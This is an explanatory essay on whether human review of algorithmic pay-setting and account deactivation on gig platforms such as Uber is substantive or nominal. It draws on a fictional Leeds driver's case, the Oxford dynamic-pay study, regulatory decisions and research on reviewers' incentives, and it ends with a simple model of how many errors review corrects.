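# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Pay and Dismissal: When Review Is Nominal and Appeals Rarely Succeed

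## Automated decisions about work and the people meant to check them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or discipline workers, partly or wholly in place of a manager. It started in ride-hailing and food delivery and has spread to many ordinary workplaces. Companies that rely on it tend to answer concerns about mistakes by saying that a person checks serious decisions and that workers can appeal. How much these safeguards protect workers depends on what the reviewer can see and change.

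### One driver's case, as an illustration

The driver in this case is fictional, but the rules she faces are based on Uber's published policies in Britain and a recent regulatory decision against the company.

Samira drives for a ride-hailing platform in Leeds. One evening her phone shows an offer of £11.20 for a five-mile trip. Software, not a manager, set that figure, and she has no rate card to work it out from. Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2025) lists inputs such as time of day, expected distance and duration, how far away the passenger is, and how busy the destination is. This is dynamic pay, which an algorithm computes for each job from changing data, with no fixed published rate. In the United States, it replaced fares calculated by the minute and the mile, according to Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained*. Samira can accept, reject or ignore the offer, and she accepts it.

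A burst water main has closed the main road, so the driver takes a detour. The trip is six and a half miles and takes eight minutes longer than estimated. The software raises her fare to cover the difference. The passenger, late for a train, gives her two stars.

Overnight, a fraud-detection system compares a driver's expected route with her actual one, detects her third long detour of the month, and flags her. In the morning she cannot log in, and she finds a message saying that she appears to have lengthened trips on purpose. This is called deactivation, the temporary or permanent blocking of a worker's platform account, which stops the worker's income from it. She appeals through the app and attaches a photograph of the road closure. Two days later she is told that a member of staff has reviewed her case and that the decision stands.

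Notice that the same detour earned her more money under one rule and cost her the account under another. Uber's British rules contain both halves. The pricing guide provides for a higher fare when a trip runs well over the estimate in distance and time, while Uber's *Understanding why drivers lose account access* gives "increasing the time or distance of a trip on purpose" as an example of fraud. What separates the two is the driver's intention, and a location trace does not record intentions. Somebody has to look into the circumstances, which is the whole case for having a person there. (Plenty of deactivations involve no accusation at all. Uber gives an expired document as the most common reason for losing access.)

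In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and had permanently removed some whose reviews stayed low. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that needless detours were among the triggers. The dispute in European law is about solely automated decisions, roughly those that seriously affect a person and are made without meaningful human involvement.

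Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions at issue. After years of investigation, the company and the two regulators still disagree about whether a person took part, and a driver who receives a two-line message on her phone is much less able to tell.

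### What counts as a review

Samira did get a human review, in the plain sense that a person examined an algorithm's decision. Hers followed a complaint, but a review can also happen before the decision takes effect. The reply did not include the details that determine whether the review was any use to her.

Nominal review exists formally but has little chance of changing a wrong decision. The review in this case would be nominal if the member of staff saw a map with two lines on it, a fraud score and a button marked "uphold", had a few minutes for the file, and could not look up road closures. This would be true even if the reviewer was conscientious. Oversight is substantive when the people doing it have the information, time, competence, authority and incentive to correct wrong decisions and the rules that produce them. Here, the reviewer would need to be able to check the closure, have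 time to open the photograph, know the city's roads, and be able to unblock the account on the spot without being penalised. The reviewer or a colleague would also need to be able to get the fraud rule changed to account for closed roads.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. A reviewer's signature alone meets neither test. The paper also borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but is influenced by the system's recommendation. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations to treat the system as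 if it were fully automated.

### Three places where a person can stand

Somebody at the platform could have stepped in at three different points, and the jobs are quite different.

One form of control is approval, in which an analyst reviews the fraud flag before the account closes and decides whether to act on it. If the analyst spots the road closure, Samira loses no income and never learns she was flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers must handle many cases quickly.

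Complaint review starts only after the account is closed and the driver has objected. The reviewer has fewer cases and, in principle, better information, since the driver can give her side. But by then the driver has lost earnings, and nobody reviews the cases of drivers who do not complain. Uber's British policy gives drivers four months to ask for a review of a deactivation for safety, risk or fraud reasons.

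Rule supervisors examine what the fraud rule does across thousands of trips rather than in a single driver's case: how many detours it flags, in which districts, and how often on days with roadworks. They can move the threshold or switch the rule off, and one such change may spare more drivers than a year of successful appeals. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that supervisors at this level notice harm to individuals late. Their supervision can also be nominal. According to the EDPS, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

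These roles work better when they connect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes layered oversight, in which people who handle single outputs can report problems to people who can change the system. In Leeds, a complaint reviewer who saw the same water main come up in a dozen appeals could report the pattern to someone able to change the system. Otherwise, each driver has to win a separate appeal over the same problem.

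The phrase "human in the loop" conveys little because it covers all of these people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where a user must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. The paper's definition includes anyone who provides feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. By that definition, the analyst who approves the block, the employee who reads the appeal and the manager who retunes the fraud rule are all in the loop. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) likewise uses one label for both a caseworker who oversees individual decisions and a strategist who decides what the system should aim for.

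Other writers use "human in the loop" much more narrowly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human in the loop as a necessary link in the decision, and an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every case. A firm could then have a human in the loop but no meaningful oversight, if that person only passes the output along. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reserves "in the loop" for approval. It uses "on the loop" for monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" for setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results. The person who answers appeals doesn't obviously fit any of these roles, since an appeal begins with the worker and not with whoever is monitoring the system.

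The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, sets out three oversight roles in separate provisions. A human being must take any decision to suspend or terminate an account, the platform must review decisions at the worker's request, and the platform must regularly evaluate its automated systems and change them where necessary. Uber's promise of "meaningful human review at all stages" of its investigations is harder to match to one of these roles because it does not specify what the reviewer can see or undo at each stage.

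### How far the practice has spread

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, in cleaning, health and care work, and translation as well as the more familiar driving and delivery, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Algorithmic management also exists outside app-based platforms. Examples include a warehouse worker whose scanner determines the next item and a shop assistant whose shifts are set by scheduling software.

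Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary greatly with the question asked. The highest come from employers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% reported that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The OECD acknowledges that this definition is very broad. A firm counts if it uses such a tool for any one of fifteen purposes, from allocating schedules to tracking location.

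Workers report far less algorithmic management. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found in a 2024–2025 survey of all member states that 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically and 21% their tasks. Automated direction of work was most common in transport, and also common in health and manufacturing. Automated evaluation was most common in finance, retail and wholesale, hospitality and information technology. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports lower figures from a separate 2024 survey: 16% of workers said that a computer program allocates their tasks to a large or some extent, and 10% that one determines when they work.

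These results are compatible, because a manager can truthfully report that the firm owns a scheduling tool even if most of the staff never deal with it. The workers' answers are the better guide to how many people are subject to automated decisions, and they suggest a sizeable minority in Europe, well below the OECD's headline figure.

The OECD's fifteen uses include rewarding good performance and sanctioning poor performance, but not setting a worker's basic rate or ending a worker's job, so these totals leave out the decisions that matter most here. Across the six countries, 23% of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance, which indicates that firms are warier as the stakes rise.

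Some managers and workers are unsure what happens when the software gets a decision wrong. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who use these tools said it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions, the most common concern, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. In Eurofound's survey, 26% of workers had some part of their work decided by a computer programme, and only a little over half of those knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement.

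### How an outsider could tell

The central question in what follows is how someone outside the company can tell whether a human check changes anything, which is harder than confirming that a procedure exists on paper.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the software and the rate at which they detect errors. The override rate alone can mislead. If a platform's reviewers examine 10,000 fraud flags and rightly cancel 200, the override rate is 2%. That could mean they caught every mistake, if 200 flags were wrong, or missed nine in ten, if 2,000 were. A high rate is not clearly reassuring either, because, as the EDPS notes, a system that needs frequent correction is probably unfit for use.

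Interpreting the figure requires an estimate of how many decisions were wrong, and that estimate can't come from the reviewers. A company can get one by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its staff catch, as the checklist also suggests. Outsiders rarely see such results, so they have to rely on the outcomes of appeals, documents that emerge in court, and cases where an independent body reached a different conclusion from the same facts.

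Nearly all of that material concerns deactivation, and its findings do not carry over to pay. A deactivation happens on a particular day, usually for a stated reason that is either true or false. Samira, for example, either padded her trips or did not. Her pay comes from hundreds of small offers, each of which she was free to refuse. Without a published rate, it is hard even to define a wrong offer. The safeguards differ accordingly. Uber's pricing guide sets out when software will recalculate a fare and describes no human review, while its deactivation policy is largely about review. The Platform Work Directive regulates automated pricing of individual jobs, but its rule that a human must decide lists only the restriction, suspension and termination of accounts and decisions of equivalent detriment. It does not mention prices.

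The same difference affects what researchers can find out. Human Rights Watch was able to ask platform workers in Texas whether an algorithm had ever deactivated them and whether they had later been cleared of wrongdoing. But if researchers asked a driver how many of last month's fares were wrong, the driver would have nothing to check them against.

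## How an algorithm sets pay and why single payments are hard to review

When Uber launched in Britain, a driver could check a payment with a calculator. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and that Uber kept a fixed share of it, 20% at first and later 25%. Because this share, called the take rate, was fixed, a disputed payment had a correct amount, which a clerk could find by checking the trip record and the arithmetic. Drivers also earned more whenever Uber charged passengers more.

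Vladimir, who has driven for Uber in London since 2016, remembers when he could work out his exact pay by entering the miles and minutes into a spreadsheet. Now, he says, the fare, the commission and the driver's payment are all "flexible", and no one knows how they relate. His account is one of eleven from workers in *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), which Tim Sharp wrote for the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions.

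### From a rate card to a single offer

Uber began replacing the formula in London in early 2023, though the date is uncertain. Binns and colleagues pieced together the timing of the national rollout from drivers' accounts because Uber had not published it. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page for a lawsuit against the company, dates variable commission in Britain to 2022.

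The process now works roughly like this. Software takes in the details of a requested trip. It uses the inputs named in Uber's pricing guide and, according to Binns and colleagues, the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, along with other factors that Uber does not disclose. The software then computes a price for the passenger and a fee for the driver, which can change independently of each other. It selects a driver and shows the fee beside a countdown, which Mehmet, another London driver in the TUC report, puts at six seconds. If the driver accepts, that fee is the pay for the trip, apart from the corrections for overruns described in Uber's pricing guide. If the driver refuses or lets the timer run out, the platform can offer the trip to someone else at the same fee or a different one. It can also store the driver's response.

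Because Uber separates the passenger's fare from the driver's fee, a driver who sees only the fee cannot work out the take rate, which is Uber's share of the fare. Samira's £11.20 could be what remains of a £14.93 fare at a 25% take rate, a £15.77 fare at 29%, or a £22.40 fare at 50%. Uber does not show drivers the fare and bars them from asking passengers for it. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers a weekly average take rate, but not the rate for each trip.

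Knowing roughly what passengers usually pay would not be enough to review a single payment either, because passengers' prices vary too. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, had 174 volunteers check prices for more than 40 routes on Uber and Lyft, with everyone checking a given route at nearly the same time. On the 30 routes it tested remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 50%.

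### What Uber has disclosed and what others infer

The formulas are secret, and the evidence for claims about them varies widely in strength. The evidence for a variable take rate is strong because it comes from Uber's own records, which drivers obtained under data protection law.

Whether Uber tailors pay to the individual driver is contested. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive describing the aim, on a call with investors in February 2024, as "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This comes close to announcing personalised pay, but he was also talking about targeting different trips at different drivers, and sending long trips to a driver who likes them is not the same as paying that driver less for them. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports Uber's denial that it personalises fares and contrasts it with academic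 research and drivers' side-by-side comparisons.

Drivers who compare phones and see different pay offers cannot tell from the offers alone why they differ. The difference could reflect an estimate of what each driver will accept, the drivers' slightly different positions, or a price experiment. *FairFare* (2025), an analysis of records pooled by American drivers, notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it tests prices but does not describe how.

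The least certain step is the last one, in which workers' acceptances and refusals shape later offers. Sharp writes that dynamic pay works by continually probing what workers will accept. A Polish platform for short shifts in shops, hospitality, logistics and healthcare did something similar when it moved its offered wages 10–20% above or below the usual level for randomly selected client accounts and recorded whether workers took the shifts. *Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (2026) uses 36,891 of these offers, of which workers accepted 84.4%, to model how acceptance responds to pay. However, the experiment varied wages by client and not by worker, so it shows a platform learning which wages fill its shifts but does not show it paying one person less because that person tends to accept.

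Drivers often behave as if the feedback were real. One told Binns and colleagues that during a quiet spell he wondered whether the system was ignoring him for refusing two jobs, and decided to take the next one whether it suited him or not. The data only weakly support this suspicion. Drivers whose hourly pay did not fall had somewhat higher acceptance rates, but the difference was small and may exist because drivers who take more jobs spend less time waiting unpaid. Mehmet suspects a cap because his income stays in the same range however many hours he works, but nobody outside the company can confirm that or rule it out.

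### The Oxford study of 1.5 million trips

The most detailed evidence on what happened to British drivers' pay comes from a study by Binns, Stein and three colleagues at Oxford. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. British and EU law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, and 258 UK drivers voluntarily shared the data Uber had sent them, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files but no identifier linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. They had no usable passenger fares for the year before dynamic pricing, so they used the earlier fixed commission as the baseline for their take-rate comparison.

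| Measure, before drivers' running costs | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only time driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of the 114 drivers with data throughout | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Median take rate | 25% | 29% |
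| Uber's revenue per trip hour after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows compare the year before the change with the year after and adjust for inflation. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with March 2023–October 2024.

Among the 114 drivers with records on both sides of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and neither hours worked nor years of experience clearly separated them. Binns and colleagues describe the average fall for these 114 drivers as larger than the fall across the whole sample, but their published figures are about 8% for these drivers and 14% for the whole sample, perhaps because only the whole-sample figures adjust for inflation. This discrepancy doesn't affect the split between drivers who earned less and those who earned more.

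Uber and its drivers most often misunderstand each other over the take rate, the share of a fare that Uber keeps. The mean supports Uber's statement that its share remained stable, but the median supports drivers' claim that Uber now takes more. The two measures can differ because the take rate varies widely between trips. Uber keeps more than half the fare on some trips, but on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid, which lowers the mean. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of their fares.

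The mean take rate also hides which trips Uber takes a larger share of. On two trips with fares of £10 and £30, a flat 25% rate gives Uber £10 of the £40. If Uber instead takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, the mean take rate is still 25%, but Uber keeps £13. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Take rates rose with the fare, so much that drivers earned less per minute on the trips that cost passengers most. They use this to explain how Uber's revenue per trip hour, net of driver pay, could rise 38% while the mean take rate stayed the same.

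Hourly pay fell mostly because drivers spent more of their time waiting for jobs. Pay per hour spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger fell by only 3%, while pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%. This implies that the share of logged-in time when drivers were busy fell from about 60% to about 53%. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the sample have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

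To test predictability, the researchers trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, and then predicted pay in another year. They scored the predictions by R-squared, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative number is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, so past trips had become a misleading guide to pay. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Sharp, in a summary for the TUC, writes that predictability "collapsed" but leaves out this recovery. The recovery matters for oversight because it suggests that pay follows a stable pattern, which people can find in pooled trip records but one driver probably can't detect from memory.

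Binns and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample covered only 258 of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and those 258 had signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with the platform than most. The study had no control group of similar drivers who stayed on the old system, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. The pricing algorithm may therefore not explain the whole drop in pay, because an influx of new drivers would lengthen waiting times under any pricing system. The variation in take rates, however, follows directly from the new pricing.

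Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Its statement, which TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) prints in full, said that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that a weekly summary shows drivers how they and Uber split the money. Neither point contradicts the study. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours, and a weekly average hides the tilt towards expensive trips.

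A newer and larger estimate of drivers' losses comes from the claimants' side of a lawsuit against Uber. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International brought a collective action in Amsterdam over Uber's pay and work allocation. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Oxera, a consultancy the group commissioned, estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. For affected Dutch drivers, the figures were €7,500 a year since 2022 and €7.15 an hour. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (MLex, 2026). Oxera's figures are best read as the claimants' case until a court tests its method.

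### Wage discrimination or supply and demand

The legal scholar Veena Dubal (2023) introduced the influential critical term "algorithmic wage discrimination" in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. It means paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas based on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply, demand and other factors. The definition covers how work is allocated as well as the price of each job, since a driver who gets fewer good trips earns less per hour even if every trip pays the standard amount.

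Dubal likens algorithmic pay-setting to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer seems willing to pay. Here, the firm pays each worker as little as that worker seems willing to accept. It can do this because it sees everybody's responses, while each worker sees only a few offers and has to guess. Dubal, who studied ride-hail drivers' organising over several years, argues that the practice conflicts with long-standing ideas of fairness in wage-setting and with the spirit of equal pay for equal work. Dubal thinks greater transparency would not be enough, so the article proposes a ban that workers cannot sign away.

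Dubal gives the example of Amazon delivery drivers who lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off. A White House document on AI treated the mistake as the harm. Dubal asks whether the harm was instead the payment system, in which small delivery firms depended on automated bonuses to cover repairs and wages. A reviewer who watched the footage could restore the bonus but would not change the payment system.

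The argument is strongest as an account of what platforms can do and have reason to do. It claims more about what Uber actually does than the public evidence supports, though Dubal's wording is careful, saying that firms pay "perhaps" as little as workers will accept. The definition is also very broad. It covers both a higher fee for everyone near a stadium after a concert and an offer trimmed to one driver's known habits, because both reflect demand and location, yet most people would object much more to the second.

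The argument for variable pay is that higher fees draw drivers to the times and places where passengers want rides, such as the end of a concert, so passengers wait less. A fixed rate gives drivers no such incentive. Uber has justified variable commission on these grounds, saying that it matches the supply of drivers with demand for rides. On this view, a fixed rate is also unfair in a way, because it pays the same for an easy trip as for a miserable one of equal length.

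Some economic theory supports making different offers for the same job. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) models a platform that approaches workers one at a time without knowing the lowest wage each would accept. In this model, even a platform that cares only about total welfare, meaning the value of the job minus the worker's cost of doing it, should limit the wages it offers, because the next worker might be able to do the job at lower cost.

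For example, a platform might have a job worth £20 and two equally suitable drivers to offer it to in turn. Each driver's minimum price is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £20. A platform seeking the best overall outcome would offer the second driver the full £20, because that is the last chance to fill the job. The expected gain, meaning the job's value minus the driver's minimum price, is then £10. The first driver should therefore take the job only if the gain would be more than £10, so the platform offers that driver £10. A platform seeking only profit would offer £7.50 and then £10. Offers rise in both cases, so a driver offered £10 cannot tell whether it is the first offer from a platform seeking the best overall outcome or the final offer from one seeking the largest profit.

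Causal evidence on personalised pay remains thin. Buchholz, Doval, Kastl and colleagues estimated that personalised prices for passengers on a ride-hailing platform raised the combined gains of the platform, drivers and passengers by 5.2%. Drivers shared in the increase, while passengers' surplus fell by 2.5%. The benefit to drivers may not extend to Samira, because drivers on that platform bid for trips and so have a say in their price, which she does not.

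*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studies a natural experiment at Lyft, which guaranteed drivers' earnings and told them more about how much they made. Both changes increased drivers' engagement with the platform. The researchers conclude, in a passage quoted by NYU Stern, that market forces should set both the passenger's price and the division of revenue. The experiment is slightly odd support for that conclusion, since Lyft limited how bad the division could be for drivers. Neither study tests how a worker's earnings change when a platform starts tailoring pay to the person.

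Research on this kind of pay also extends beyond ride-hailing. In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a brief for the US think tank Equitable Growth, Dubal and a co-author examined 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers. They judged 20 of them at high risk of enabling such pay, most prominently in healthcare, customer service, logistics and retail. Sixteen of the 20 linked their products to payroll or personnel systems, and only a few offered workers a built-in way to review or contest a decision. The brief has stronger evidence of what the products can do than of their actual effect on wages, much of which it infers.

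### What a reviewer can do with one payment

An ordinary reviewer could settle some pay complaints easily. Mehmet sometimes takes the M25 to the airport because passengers with a flight to catch ask for it. It is longer but faster than the route the app recommends, and he says Uber refuses to pay for the extra miles. A reviewer with the route and the passenger's account could check his claim in minutes, but in his experience review is only nominal. He has contacted support repeatedly and now takes a promise to "escalate" as a sign that the complaint is about to be dropped.

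A complaint that an offer was simply too low is harder to review. Khurram, also in London, describes a return job of 240 miles between Heathrow and Birmingham for £90. A reviewer opening that file would see a fee that the software had calculated and displayed as designed. There is no rate card to compare it with and no promise that Uber has visibly broken. If the driver took the job, the file would also show that he accepted the fee. A driver in the Oxford study who challenged Uber over the gap between the fare and his pay recalled being told, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". By that reasoning, no payment can be wrong, because drivers are paid only for jobs they have accepted.

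Reviewers have no agreed figure for Uber's normal share to compare the offer with. *FairFare* found an average US take rate of 30% in records from 2017 to 2024. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the business scholar Len Sherman examined 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas and put the rate above 50% in many American cities by 2026. Uber disputes this and says it kept 21% of fares on average in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. These figures cover different places and dates. They also use different definitions, because Uber subtracts insurance and fees owed to third parties before calculating its share.

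Those deductions are also hard to check. Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route and found that the insurance and operating costs Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service did not explain the range. Reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. We would expect this pattern if Uber calculated the cost from the gap between the fare and the driver's pay, though one driver's trips cannot establish that it does. Either way, a reviewer could not use the reported cost as an independent check on whether the split was fair.

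The number of offers is a separate obstacle to review. On a platform that makes a million offers a day, reviewing each for one minute would take about 16,700 hours, or some 2,080 eight-hour shifts, every day. A large company could afford to review one offer in a hundred, which would take about 21 shifts a day, but the reviewers would have the same problem as the person with Khurram's file.

The amounts are also small enough to escape notice. When the take rate on a £20 fare rises from 25% to 29%, the driver loses 80p, which few people would take the time to dispute. At 60 such trips a week for 48 weeks, the loss comes to about £2,300 a year. The change is also hard for a driver to detect because the take rate now varies so much from trip to trip. If it typically varied by 15 percentage points, a driver would need roughly 220 trips from before the change and 220 from after it to have a good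 chance of distinguishing a four-point rise from random variation. The driver would also need to know what the passenger paid for each trip.

Pooled records make such shifts visible. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union analysis of tax data on more than 1.4 million trips, found that the average amount Uber kept per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025), by the American workers' advocacy group NELP, reports that average weekly earnings fell between 2023 and 2024, from $531 to $513 for Uber drivers and from $370 to $318 for Lyft drivers. It attributes this to upfront pricing, but weekly earnings would also fall if drivers worked fewer hours.

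Hours also matter because most of the drop in hourly pay in the Oxford data came from time spent waiting, which depends on how many drivers the platform signs up and how it shares out the work. Waiting produces no payment, so a reviewer could check every payment those drivers received and correct every error without noticing the waiting time.

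## Why human reviewers tend to confirm the algorithm

A reviewer has more to examine in a deactivation than in a fare. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides for officials in Minnesota, describes algorithms that spot suspicious activity and human reviewers who provide "an extra layer of protection". According to the slides, the "vast majority" of decisions about account access involve human review. This does not show how often reviewers disagree with the software, and their working conditions give several reasons to expect that they seldom do.

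### A flagged case on the reviewer's desk

Suppose Samira's file goes to Daniel, a support agent who must close 60 cases in an eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. His screen shows the expected route, the route she drove, her two earlier detours that month and a fraud score of 91 out of 100.

Everything on that screen came from the system that flagged her. Even if Daniel studies it carefully, he will see the same long detour the software detected, and his agreement will add almost nothing about why she took it. The evidence that would clear her is in the photograph she attached to her appeal and in the council's traffic notices. Unless he opens one of them, he is only checking the software's result against the data it used.

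Warehouses have the same problem. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnography of Amazon warehouse workers that included 16 interviews, describes scanners that record picking, packing and stowing but miss jobs such as clearing empty containers or training colleagues. One worker who trains others has to enter a code by hand to explain the time, because to the computer, she said, "I'm doing nothing". A manager who checked her low output only against the scanner record would find it confirmed.

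Daniel's eight minutes are invented, but there is some evidence of hurried review at real companies. A 2021 Bloomberg article on Amazon's app-based delivery service, Amazon Flex (reproduced in the AI Incident Database), reported that managers typically gave drivers' complaints a hasty review, if any, because the managers had their own performance standards to meet. A former call-centre employee described dozens of part-time seasonal workers, with little training, handling issues for millions of drivers. According to Newshub's *Amazon drivers fired by automated emails as algorithm makes judgement calls* (2021), Amazon replied that these stories did not match most drivers' experience and that it investigates all driver appeals. Both accounts could be accurate, since an investigation can be hasty. The allegations are five years old and come partly from former staff, so they are weak evidence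 about Amazon today.

More time would not necessarily fix this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Twenty minutes would help Daniel if he could look up road closures, but without that information he would spend longer looking at the same two lines on a map.

He may also lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online crowdworkers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Of the errors the researchers had planted, participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though the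 rules were printed on every screen. A false fraud flag is closer to this last type, because every number in Samira's file is correct and the mistake is treating the detour as deliberate.

Reviewers often don't find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they can't learn from them. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with human resources and banking professionals, followed by interviews with 13 of them. The interviewees complained of getting no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Daniel could confirm many wrong blocks and learn nothing from them, because the drivers' accounts stay closed and he moves on to the next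 case.

Even if the reviewer opens the photograph and believes Samira, he may be unable to lift the block. If only the fraud team can do that, he can forward the file with a note, but a colleague looking at the same score makes the decision. How much Uber's review team could do became an issue in Dutch litigation. Reviewers can also limit themselves. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

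Daniel also risks more trouble by unblocking Samira than by confirming the block. If he unblocks her and she keeps padding trips, the next investigator will find his name beside the decision. If he wrongly confirms the block, she looks for other work and probably nobody reopens the file. If a wrong unblocking caused ten times as much trouble as a wrong confirmation, a reviewer who cared only about avoiding trouble would confirm the block unless he was more than 91% sure that she was innocent. If both mistakes caused equal trouble, he would unblock her at anything above 50%.

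The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, since there is little public evidence on how platforms treat their reviewers' mistakes. Incentives can also favour the worker. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a controlled experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys on algorithmic performance ratings. When managers could choose whether to follow the algorithm, their wish to protect workplace relationships brought back the bias it was supposed to remove. Daniel has no such relationship to protect, because he will never meet Samira.

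### A simple model of correction

These obstacles come at different stages, and an error has to get past all of them. A wrong decision is corrected only if it reaches a person, that person notices the mistake, and the person both can and does change the result. The share of wrong decisions corrected is therefore

P(reaches a human) × P(human notices the error) × P(human can and does change the result),

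where each probability applies only to the cases that got through the previous stage.

If half of 1,000 wrong deactivations reach a reviewer, 500 cases are reviewed. If reviewers notice the mistake in 40% of those, or 200 cases, and change the outcome in half of them, 100 drivers get their accounts back. In the formula, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, so review corrects 10% of the errors even though none of the three rates looks alarming on its own.

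| Arrangement | Reaches a human | Human notices | Result changes | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Every case reaches a reviewer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Reviewers notice every error | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Reviewers fix every error they notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Every case reaches a reviewer, but hurried staff notice half as many errors | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% |
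| All three factors at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

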